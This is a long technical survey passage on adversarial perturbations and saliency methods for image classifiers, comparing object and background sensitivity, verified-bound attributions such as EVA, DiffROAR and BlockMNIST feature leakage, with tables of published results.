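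The dual-norm formula offers another explanation. If the difference between two logits is m and changes linearly with slopes g, then Robustness-S in L2 is m/‖g_S‖₂. The squared norms inside and outside S add up to a constant, so the set that minimizes one criterion also maximizes the other, and it consists of the pixels with the steepest slopes. For a linear classifier, therefore, no ranking could beat gradient magnitude on either criterion. Greedy-AS can do better only where the network is nonlinear or pixels reach the limits of their range.

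The random order is a useful control. On ImageNet, it beat Greedy, SHAP and leave-one-out when the attack was on the relevant set. Greedy-AS scored 44, while a score of 58 is slightly worse than the random order's.

### Why not simply black the region out?

A common alternative to an attack is to delete a region by painting it black, grey or some other reference colour. Hsieh and colleagues object that this favours pixels whose colour is far from the reference. Painting a black dog black changes nothing, so the dog appears not to matter. They prove that, for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients, a pixel that already has the reference value gets a score of zero, even if it is the main reason for the prediction.

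Their evidence comes from the deletion test, which replaces the top-ranked pixels with a reference value and measures how much of the class score survives. A low result is supposed to mean a good ranking. These are the MNIST results with black and with white as the reference:

| Ranking | Deleted pixels turn black | Deleted pixels turn white |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66.36 | 647.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 119.91 | 956.88 |
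| Input gradient | 214.81 | 364.01 |
| Greedy-AS | 252.44 | 223.99 |
| Random order | 453.01 | 495.91 |

SHAP and leave-one-out both use black as their reference value. They rank first and second when the test also uses black, but do worse than a random order when it uses white. Greedy-AS's performance changes little between the two, though it does worse than the plain gradient when the test uses black.

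A small perturbation can make a pixel lighter or darker, so it can also reveal places where missing ink matters. In a targeted version of Robustness-S, the perturbation must change the prediction to a chosen class. For a handwritten 7 with 9 as the target, the selected pixels lie at the upper left, where extra ink would close the loop. With 2 as the target, they lie at the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would go. Leave-one-out with a black reference cannot find these places because they are already black.

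Small perturbations avoid the need for a reference colour, but they require a choice of norm, and these experiments used only L2. The valid range of pixel values still limits pixels unequally, since a black pixel can only get lighter. The selected set is also rather unstable. Greedy-AS scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 (nearby images give the same set) to 1 (they give completely different sets), compared with 0.45 for the gradient and 0.85 for a random order.

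### Replacing attacks with verified bounds

A failed attack does not prove that a region is safe, so Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) replaced attacks with guaranteed bounds in a method called EVA, presented in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. They also point out that Greedy-AS can require more than 50,000 attacks to explain one image.

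EVA uses software that computes these bounds for a network's output. The simplest version starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges cover every allowed perturbation, but they widen through the layers because the calculation doesn't account for how units' values depend on each other. If two units equal x₁, their difference is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

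Fel and colleagues define the adversarial overlap as the largest amount by which any rival class c′ can exceed the predicted class c within a set of perturbations B:

AO(B) = max [f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)], over all δ in B and all c′ ≠ c

Subtracting the guaranteed minimum for class c from the highest guaranteed maximum among its rivals gives an upper bound, which can be written AO⁺(B). If this bound is zero or negative, no perturbation in B can make a rival overtake the predicted class. The score of a region u is the amount by which the bound falls when u has to stay fixed:

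EVA(u) = AO⁺(B) − AO⁺(B with u fixed)

Suppose that when every pixel can change, the logit for "dog" is at least 3 and the logit for "cat" is at most 5, so the cat logit can exceed the dog logit by at most 2. When the dog's head is held fixed, the limits become 4 and 3.5, and this bound falls to −0.5. The head's score is the size of that drop, 2.5. Because the new bound is negative, it also proves that no allowed change outside the head can make the classifier prefer "cat" to "dog".

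The guarantee applies to each upper bound separately. The difference between two bounds may be larger or smaller than the true difference, so the ranking of regions is not certain. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA eventually selects the best set for Robustness-S, but the proof treats the overlap as exact. It also covers only sets with at least as many pixels as the closest adversarial perturbation changes. Under L∞, the norm they used in their tests on small images, that perturbation can change nearly every pixel.

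Each cell of a 12 by 12 grid was scored. The table gives Robustness-S_r, for which lower is better. These values are on a different scale from Hsieh and colleagues' results.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.612 |
| EVA | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.758 |
| Input gradient | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.769 |

EVA explained 500 MNIST images in 1.29 seconds, compared with 335 for Greedy-AS. It also did much better on the deletion test for MNIST (0.089 against 0.260). On Robustness-S_r, which Fel and colleagues note is biased towards Greedy-AS because both use PGD, EVA barely improved on the gradient. A version that replaced the guaranteed bounds with random sampling did about as well (0.067 on MNIST and 0.022 on CIFAR-10), so there is little reason to think that the guarantee itself improves a ranking by this measure.

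### The limits of verification

EVA works best with tight bounds, which take a lot of computation. On MNIST, the simplest interval method gave an average bound of 4.58 and a deletion score of 0.148, while a combination of three methods gave 1.55 and 0.089. Only the MNIST network was small enough for that combination. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues sampled random perturbations, recorded the range of values they produced in the second-to-last layer, and applied verification only from that layer onward. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the bounds in this version are not guaranteed.

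Other researchers use verification to find a set of pixels that are enough to determine the label. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees the same label under any allowed change to the other pixels. The explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel from the set would break the guarantee. In Hsieh and colleagues' terms, a set is sufficient at a given ε when its Robustness-S̄_r is greater than ε.

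The usual algorithm lets one pixel vary at a time, together with all the pixels already found harmless, and uses the verifier to check whether the label can change. The verifier often runs out of time on large networks. When it does, the pixel stays in the explanation, which can grow to cover much of the image. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) instead sorts pixels into those that are provably harmless, those for which the verifier has found a change of label, and those that remain unknown. For an MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the pixels with a known change of label formed a small group that suggested a recognisable change in the digit.

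That network came from research on training classifiers for provable robustness, so the result does not show that the method works on ordinary networks of similar size. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that verification still does not scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Why the smallest perturbation rarely outlines the object

Without masks to confine the attack to one region, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes an image's label may fall mostly on the background, even if the classifier is more sensitive to each pixel of the object. Where the network is nearly linear, this perturbation follows the gradient, so it changes every pixel with a nonzero slope. Suppose a bird fills 5,000 of an image's 50,000 pixels and its slopes are twice as steep as those of the background. Each pixel contributes to the effect in proportion to its squared slope. If the background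 slope is 1, the bird contributes 20,000 and the background contributes 45,000, which is more than two thirds of the total.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, add a second cause. A small, well-chosen change can grow as it passes through the layers, so the cheapest way to alter the label may be to exploit this growth rather than to change anything recognisable. They discourage it by penalising changes inside the network. Their search minimises

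(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖₂² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

M is the predicted class's score minus the highest rival score, and T is a target below zero, here −2, so the first term pushes the image into another class. The middle term is the perceptual penalty, which sums over a chosen range of layers, where C⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l. Its weight λ′ is 10,000, compared with 1 for the ordinary L2 term. The saliency map is the squared change at each pixel, averaged over the three colours and then blurred.

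They tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the VGG-19 network. For each map, they kept the pixels above a threshold and drew a box around the largest connected patch. They counted a failure if the area shared by this box and the true box was less than half the total area the two covered. The table gives the failure rate for three kinds of threshold. Grad-CAM is a common method that builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer.

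| Map | Fixed value | Fixed share of pixels | Multiple of the image's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation without the penalty | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Perturbation with the penalty | 44% | 44% | 43% |
| With the penalty, multiplied by the gradient | 41% | 43% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| Grad-CAM | 49% | 51% | 48% |

The penalty improves results by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Even without it, the perturbation does slightly better than Grad-CAM, given a suitable threshold and enough blur. The choice of layers to penalise matters at least as much as the penalty itself. In a trial on the first 1,000 photographs, Elliott and colleagues got failure rates from 42.5%, with the penalty on a range of middle layers, to 57.4%, with it on a single late layer. Those photographs also make up half of the final test set, so the reported scores may slightly overstate the method's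 performance.

Their failures include maps that highlight children beside a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. A localisation test counts these as errors, although the classifier may be responding to the children. The penalty also changes the question by ruling out perturbations that greatly alter the middle layers. A classifier is still sensitive to those perturbations, even when their pattern looks meaningless to a person.

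### Controls

A region's score means little without a baseline, and the simplest is random noise of the same size in the same mask. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the loss is ε times the L2 norm of the slopes. In the example with regions A and B, noise typically changes the loss by 10ε in A and 20ε in B, while the L∞ attack changes it by 100ε in A and 40ε in B. The attack therefore has ten times the effect of noise in A but only twice the effect in B. Noise would rank B first because A's lead under the attack depends on coordinating many small changes.

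Using masks of equal area removes the advantage of larger regions and avoids the problems of dividing by area afterwards. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) does this for deletion by fixing the area, searching for the smooth mask of that area with the greatest effect, and repeating the search for other areas. The masks must be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find meaningless patterns that act like adversarial perturbations. For attacks, the masks should also have similar shapes, because scattered pixels sample the whole image, unlike a compact patch.

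Shifting a mask preserves its area and shape. The experimenter moves an object's outline to other positions, repeats the attack, and ranks the original score among the shifted ones. If all positions are otherwise alike, the original has a one in 20 chance of beating 19 random positions by luck. But positions often differ, because photographers put their subjects in the middle. In a test where a method must pick a single point on the object, Elliott and colleagues found that always choosing the centre of the image succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% for their unpenalised perturbation and 85.1% for the penalised one. Mirroring the mask from left to right helps with objects away from the middle, because it preserves the mask's distance from the centre.

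Neighbouring masks need a gap between them. Each unit in a convolutional network responds to a patch of the image called its receptive field, so a change just outside an object also affects units centred on the object. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, without pooling, give a receptive field of 21 by 21 pixels. Leaving a strip 10 pixels wide on each side of the boundary out of both masks would prevent any unit in those layers from having both regions in its receptive field. Deeper networks have receptive fields too large for complete separation. In VGG-16, which Fel and colleagues used for ImageNet, units in the last convolutional layer have receptive fields 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. A margin can then separate the regions only in the early layers, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several margin widths to see whether the ranking of regions holds.

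## What have attacks confined to objects or backgrounds found?

An attack that changes only the background can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image. But when researchers have tested both regions in the same way, classifiers have usually been more sensitive to changes in the object. The two studies that seem to disagree most used different norms, masks and search methods, so their results may be compatible.

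### Attacks outside the object

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran PGD against Inception v3 on nine photographs. A detection network drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the attack could change only pixels outside the box. The classifier's mean confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to about 0.0002, and after the attack the correct class was not among its top ten guesses for any photograph.

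The classifier mislabeled one of the nine, a kite, as an umbrella even before the attack. Its mean confidence on the other eight before the attack was 0.80.

The share of the image outside the box ranged from 15.5% to 76%, and confidence generally fell lower when that share was larger. It ended below 0.000003 in the five photographs with at least 48% of their pixels outside the box, and stayed above 0.00009 in the other four. That fits an L∞ attack, whose effect tends to grow with the size of the region, although nine photographs are too few to establish a trend. Even the smallest background, at 15.5% of the pixels, was enough to change the label, with confidence in "hammer" falling from 0.93 to 0.0004.

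This experiment shows that backgrounds can be attacked, but not that they are more sensitive than objects, because Rothberg and colleagues did not run the same attack inside the boxes. They also do not report the attack's ε. The boxes were loose, and a few altered pixels belonged to the objects. The attack also left no gap around the boxes, so many altered pixels shared receptive fields with the objects.

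Their larger tests used small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 PGD steps at ε = 0.3. The attack changed everything outside a fixed central area, rather than locating the object in each image. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the remaining 59.26% accuracy is notable.

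The average losses allow a rough comparison of regions:

| Attack on the ordinary network | Loss on MNIST | Loss on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Outside the central area | 61.80 | 2.96 |
| Whole image | 68.19 | 54.00 |

On MNIST, attacking only the outer pixels did almost as much damage as attacking all of them. These pixels are black in most digits, so training does little to shape how the network responds to changes there. If the central area is smaller than the digit, the outer pixels also include the ends of some strokes. On CIFAR-10, attacking only the outer pixels produced about a twentieth of the loss.

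Rothberg and colleagues also trained networks on images whose outer pixels had been attacked. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the loss under the outer attack from 2.96 to 0.23, but it reduced the loss under the whole-image attack only from 54.00 to 45.37. Most of the network's vulnerability evidently remained in the centre, where the object usually is.

### One pixel in the object or the background

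Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, attacked objects and backgrounds separately. They used segmentation software to separate the two, then searched each region for a single pixel whose change would alter the label. The pixel could take any colour. They searched with differential evolution, a gradient-free method that keeps a set of candidate changes, combines them to produce new ones, and retains those that lower the classifier's confidence most.

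The table gives the share of images for which the search succeeded, out of 500 for each CIFAR-10 network and 420 for each ImageNet network.

| Network | Images | Whole image | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 11.19% | 10.71% | 6.90% |
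| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 3.81% | 3.81% | 1.43% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 3.57% | 3.10% | 0.95% |

The object was more vulnerable than the background in all six networks, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3. Searching the object alone worked almost as well as searching the whole image. However, the ImageNet rates are based on few successes. For ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 13 images when confined to the object and 4 when confined to the background.

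The search missed some changes that would have altered the classifier's prediction. A five-pixel attack can make any change that a three-pixel attack can, yet on the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 the background success rate fell from 51.4% with three pixels to 48.2% with five. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes. Counting an attack as successful if any of these searches succeeded raised the five-pixel rate from 48.2% to 66.8% for the background and from 79.0% to 90.6% for the object. The extra searches narrowed the gap between the regions from about 31 points to 24.

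### Can both results be right?

Differences in norm, area and search could explain why the two studies' results differ. This is an inference, since neither study varied the norm while holding everything else fixed.

Rothberg and colleagues' L∞ attack could combine small changes across a background that filled about half the image. A one-pixel attack needs one very influential pixel, so a larger region helps only by offering more candidates. For the same classifier, many small changes could therefore work well in the background while one large change works better on the object, as with regions A and B in the earlier example.

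The search method probably matters less. PGD follows the gradient and seldom depends on chance, whereas differential evolution can miss a rare vulnerable pixel. Wang and colleagues also started each search with 400 candidates spread over the whole image, and those outside the chosen region had no effect. The smaller region therefore started with fewer effective candidates, which would favour the object only where it fills most of the image.

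The two studies also disagree less than their headline figures imply. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset both used, both sets of results suggest that classifiers rely on the object, or at least on the centre of the image.

A study with random noise in place of an attack checks whether area explains the object's greater sensitivity. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They added noise to the object or the background at seven strengths and measured accuracy. Their score for a model is

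(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg and a_fg are the accuracies with a noisy background and a noisy object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the score is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. Positive scores mean that noise on the object does more harm.

On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. The first test used the same noise strength for every pixel, so a larger region received a larger total perturbation. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with noise of equal L2 norm in both regions and got similar results, so area is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

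Results varied considerably around the average. Many models were often more sensitive to the background in photographs of ships and birds. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger. Even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of 30 brightness steps, enough to obscure fine detail, so the test provides little evidence about the very small perturbations that an input gradient describes.

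### Separate limits for object and background

A single ε for the whole image ignores the fact that people look mainly at the object. The dual-perturbation attack of Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, sets a small limit for the object, ε_F, and a larger one for the background, ε_B. It looks for the perturbation that maximises

J(x + δ) + λ · S(x + δ), with ‖δ_F‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖δ_B‖ ≤ ε_B

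Here δ_F and δ_B are the parts of the perturbation on the object and the background. S is the share of a viewer's gaze that a separate model predicts will fall on the object. Raising λ makes the attack avoid background changes that would draw the eye. In each round, the algorithm takes one PGD step for each region, brings each part back within its own limit, and combines them.

Tong and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 they had adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of size 2. A dual-perturbation attack, with limits of 2 on the object and 20 on the background, reduced its accuracy on ten ImageNet classes to below 10%. Training on dual perturbations instead improved accuracy under this attack by up to 40 percentage points. The test set had only 100 images, so each image changes the accuracy by one percentage point.

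The attack allowed much larger changes in the background than in the object, so the low accuracy does not show that this network was especially sensitive to backgrounds. If the background fills 45% of a 224 by 224 image, an L2 size of 20 allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value there, compared with fewer than 2 in the object. To first order, the background contributes more to the rise in the loss unless the object's gradient is over ten times as long as the background's. The network had also never trained on perturbations as large as the background's in any part of the image. A fair comparison would repeat the attack with the two limits swapped.

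### Training on the object alone

If background pixels only give an attacker more pixels to change, removing them should make a classifier more robust. In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) painted the background black in the training and test images. They used German traffic signs and small crops of everyday objects from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined. They attacked with ten-step PGD at 8/255, which could change only the object in the masked images.

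| Training | Images | MS-COCO, no attack | MS-COCO, PGD | Signs, no attack | Signs, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full | 79.46% | 2.28% | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Ordinary | Object only | 81.64% | 3.01% | 98.04% | 38.38% |
| Adversarial | Full | 61.51% | 30.80% | 89.54% | 55.25% |
| Adversarial | Object only | 72.92% | 53.62% | 91.20% | 64.57% |

Removing the background made almost no difference to the ordinary MS-COCO network's accuracy under PGD attack, but it raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by almost 23 points.

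The masks also changed how many pixels the attacker could alter, as Vaishnavi and colleagues acknowledge. Objects filled about 56% of the MS-COCO crops and 25% of the sign images. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √n rule, having fewer pixels to alter would weaken the attack by about a quarter on MS-COCO and by half on the signs. This fits the results for ordinary training, where only the signs gained much, but not those for adversarial training, where MS-COCO gained more than twice as much as the signs.

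A black background also gives the network a sharp outline of the object, which the attacker cannot erase by changing the background. To separate these effects, researchers could also attack only the object in a network trained on full images, and train a network on images with random masks of the same area.

### Swapping backgrounds without a gradient

Replacing a background is a different test from perturbing it, because the new background can contain evidence for another class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

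For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background did this for 52% of objects that were not insects.

These are worst cases from a search over many backgrounds. To measure the average effect, Xiao and colleagues compared random backgrounds from the object's own class with random backgrounds from any class. Both sets contain the same cutting and pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy reflects the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 82.3% accurate with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% accurate with backgrounds from any class. The gap was 6 to 14 points for the five ImageNet networks they tested and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

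Xiao and colleagues also report that a classifier trained on the nine classes needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it got the original right but failed when the object had a random background. Some of those failures may have happened because the new background was misleading, not because the original one was necessary. Networks trained on backgrounds alone provide better evidence that backgrounds carry useful information, since they classified 40% to 50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

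The 87.5% from swapping and the near-total success of some background attacks have different causes. Swapping changes the scene, for example from a forest to a beach, while a PGD attack on the background leaves the scene recognizable. The PGD attack could therefore fool even a classifier that ignores scenery.

### Medical images, faces and newer models

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that answer questions about medical images by changing only the background. For each of 1,000 scans and photographs, segmentation software marked the area needed for diagnosis, and the attack could change only the ten largest square patches outside it, by up to 16/255. The attack computed the perturbations on four image models and tested them on six different target models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

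A language model scored each wrong diagnosis from 0 to 1, giving high scores to those that were clinically plausible. The average was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the attack made one specialised medical model choose the wrong class more than 90% of the time.

These results do not show that the models used the background before the attack, because part of the attack's objective rewards drawing a model's attention away from the diagnostic area and towards the altered patches. Without that part, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.27. Ghosh and colleagues did not run the same attack on the diagnostic area. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confines its perturbations to the diseased area in skin and eye images, but it attacks different models, so comparing the two studies cannot show which region is more vulnerable.

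Research on faces has compared much smaller regions. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) trims a printed forehead patch from different sides. Removing the strip just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the patch's effect, while trimming the top made little difference. Both cuts shrink the patch, so the difference suggests that location matters. The result may not hold for other face-recognition models, which seem to weight the same facial features differently, according to *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025).

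Newer kinds of classifier also differ in how much background changes affect them. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared OpenCLIP, a vision transformer that matches images to text, with a diffusion classifier on 20 ImageNet classes. A diffusion classifier turns an image generator into a classifier by adding noise to the image and picking the class description that best helps the generator predict that noise. The backgrounds were edited without using either model's gradient.

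| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

Removing the background barely changed OpenCLIP's accuracy, but a conflicting texture lowered it by more than 7 points. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell 10 points without the background and 19 with the same texture. Fathi and colleagues attribute these larger drops to its scoring rule, which adds up prediction errors over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

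## Does sensitivity to a region mean that the classifier relies on it?

Sensitivity to a region does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies on it. The gradient can be steep in a region that contributes nothing to the classifier's answer, and zero in a region that the classifier depends on heavily. In some ordinary convolutional networks, the pixels with the steepest gradients were less useful for recognising the class than those with the shallowest. Removing a region tests reliance more directly, but the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

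### Two small counterexamples

Suppose a network computes its score for "bird" as

10 · min(b, 0.3) + t

where b is the brightness of the beak and t is the brightness of a twig. In one photograph, b is 0.9 and t is 0.1, so the score is 3.1. The beak's contribution stopped growing at a brightness of 0.3, so its slope is 0, while the twig's slope is 1. An attack on the beak achieves nothing unless it darkens the beak by more than 0.6. Yet blacking out the beak removes 3 of the 3.1 points, and blacking out the twig removes only 0.1.

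Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call this saturation problem a significant drawback of plain gradients. It arises inside the network, so measuring the difference between logits instead of the loss does not fix it. Integrated gradients handles this case better because it averages the slope along a path from a black image to the actual one. The beak's slope is 10 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, an average of 3.33. Multiplying that by the brightness of 0.9 gives the correct contribution of 3.

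Integrated gradients can also miss inputs that affect the output. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an output (x₁ − x₂)² when both inputs equal 1. Both slopes are zero all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the plain gradient and integrated gradients each give both inputs a score of zero. Yet setting either input to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

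The opposite failure, sensitivity without reliance, can occur when a classifier looks for the same evidence in several places. Suppose an object can appear in any of five positions, and the classifier adds up five numbers, each +1 for one class, −1 for the other and 0 if the position is empty. If the second position holds +1 and the others are empty, the total is 1, and its slope is 1 with respect to each of the five numbers. An L∞ attack of size ε lowers the total by 5ε, and four fifths of that drop comes from the empty positions. Yet setting those positions to zero doesn't change the total, because they are already zero. Changing the norm doesn't help, since all five positions get equal scores under L1, L2 and L∞.

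The slopes in this example are correct, because adding evidence for the other class at an empty position would change the answer. Hsieh and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their method marked where extra ink would turn a 7 into a 9. Marking such places is an error only when someone reads the map as a record of what the classifier used.

### DiffROAR

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the inference on real images. They call it assumption (A): the larger the magnitude of an input value's gradient, the more that value matters to the prediction.

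Their measure builds on ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. Blanking most of an image produces a picture unlike those the network was trained on, so accuracy may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. ROAR therefore trains a new network on the blanked images.

Shah and colleagues first train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, the other keeps only the bottom k%, and both set the remaining pixels to zero. Finally, they train a new network of the same design on each copy, measure its accuracy on test images with the same kind of masking, and subtract:

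DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the two accuracies are 70% and 60%, the score is 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

The table shows the results for k of 5% and above, averaged over five runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

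| Images | Network | Standard model | Robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and much higher |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below about k = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below about k = 40% | Positive |

At k = 10% on SVHN, the robust models scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard one. On all four datasets, scores rose with the ε used in adversarial training. The only clearly positive result for a standard model came from a fully connected network, so it gives little reason to expect the same from convolutional ones.

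Three other convolutional designs gave less extreme results. At k = 20%, the standard models scored about −5 points (DenseNet-121), 2 points (Inception v3) and 1 point (VGG-11), while robust versions trained at ε = 6/255 scored about 15. These experiments are stronger evidence that a standard model's gradient gives a poor ranking than that it gives a reversed one.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. Photographs contain a lot of duplicate information, so an object can be recognisable from a sparse scatter of pixels. High accuracy on the lowest-ranked pixels may therefore come from information that the original network never used.

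### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the informative region is known. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, holds a square with diagonal lines and is unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

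Standard and robust models both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard models' gradients were large in the null block as well as in the digit, in both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network. The robust models' gradients were large only in the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They attribute it to the gradient highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, as in the example with five positions. They tested this explanation on a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradients of standard models trained on these images highlighted the digit and not the null block. These models had also learned to use only the top block, since their accuracy dropped to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

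Shah and colleagues also tested whether standard models have poor gradients because of randomness left over from their starting weights. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, and the two sets of values were uncorrelated, so the starting weights probably play little part.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, where an image consists of several blocks and the evidence appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. For extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, they showed that one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin has a loss gradient of equal size in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. In practice, a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way while classifying images of ten values with 100% accuracy. An adversarially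 trained version gave the block with the evidence a larger gradient, so such a network could have learned to do this.

By the dual-norm rule, a small attack confined to the null block of a BlockMNIST image should therefore noticeably raise a standard model's loss, even though the block carries no information. A stronger attack would not correct the mistaken impression that the model relies on the block, because drawing a digit there could change the model's answer.

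Some later work describes leakage as a form of reliance. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a classifier's reliance on uninformative parts of the image, and *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) also uses BlockMNIST to study reliance on irrelevant features. Yang and colleagues edited a network's weights using a single clean example, which reduced a leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell from 99.17% to 99.03%. Blanking the null block hardly affected predictions in the original experiments, so a lower score is evidence that the map is cleaner but doesn't show that the classifier has stopped using the block.

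However, the blanking check could miss some effects because it compared labels and not scores. On a task this easy, a score can change a lot before the label does. When Shah and colleagues covered small patches of the image one at a time, the resulting occlusion maps also marked the null block, so changes there do affect the standard models' output. This may be partly because none of the training images contains a half-covered square.

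### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a different objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

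Suppose an image has two pixels, and the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2x₁ and −2x₁. The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0). Adding 10x₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 10). The second pixel then looks five times as important as the first, although it has no effect on any prediction.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps based on the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps based on the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the alteration, because it has no effect on the loss.

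FGSM is immune to this problem because it uses the loss gradient. For an image with correct class y, logits z and probabilities p, that gradient is

∇J = −∇z_y + Σ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

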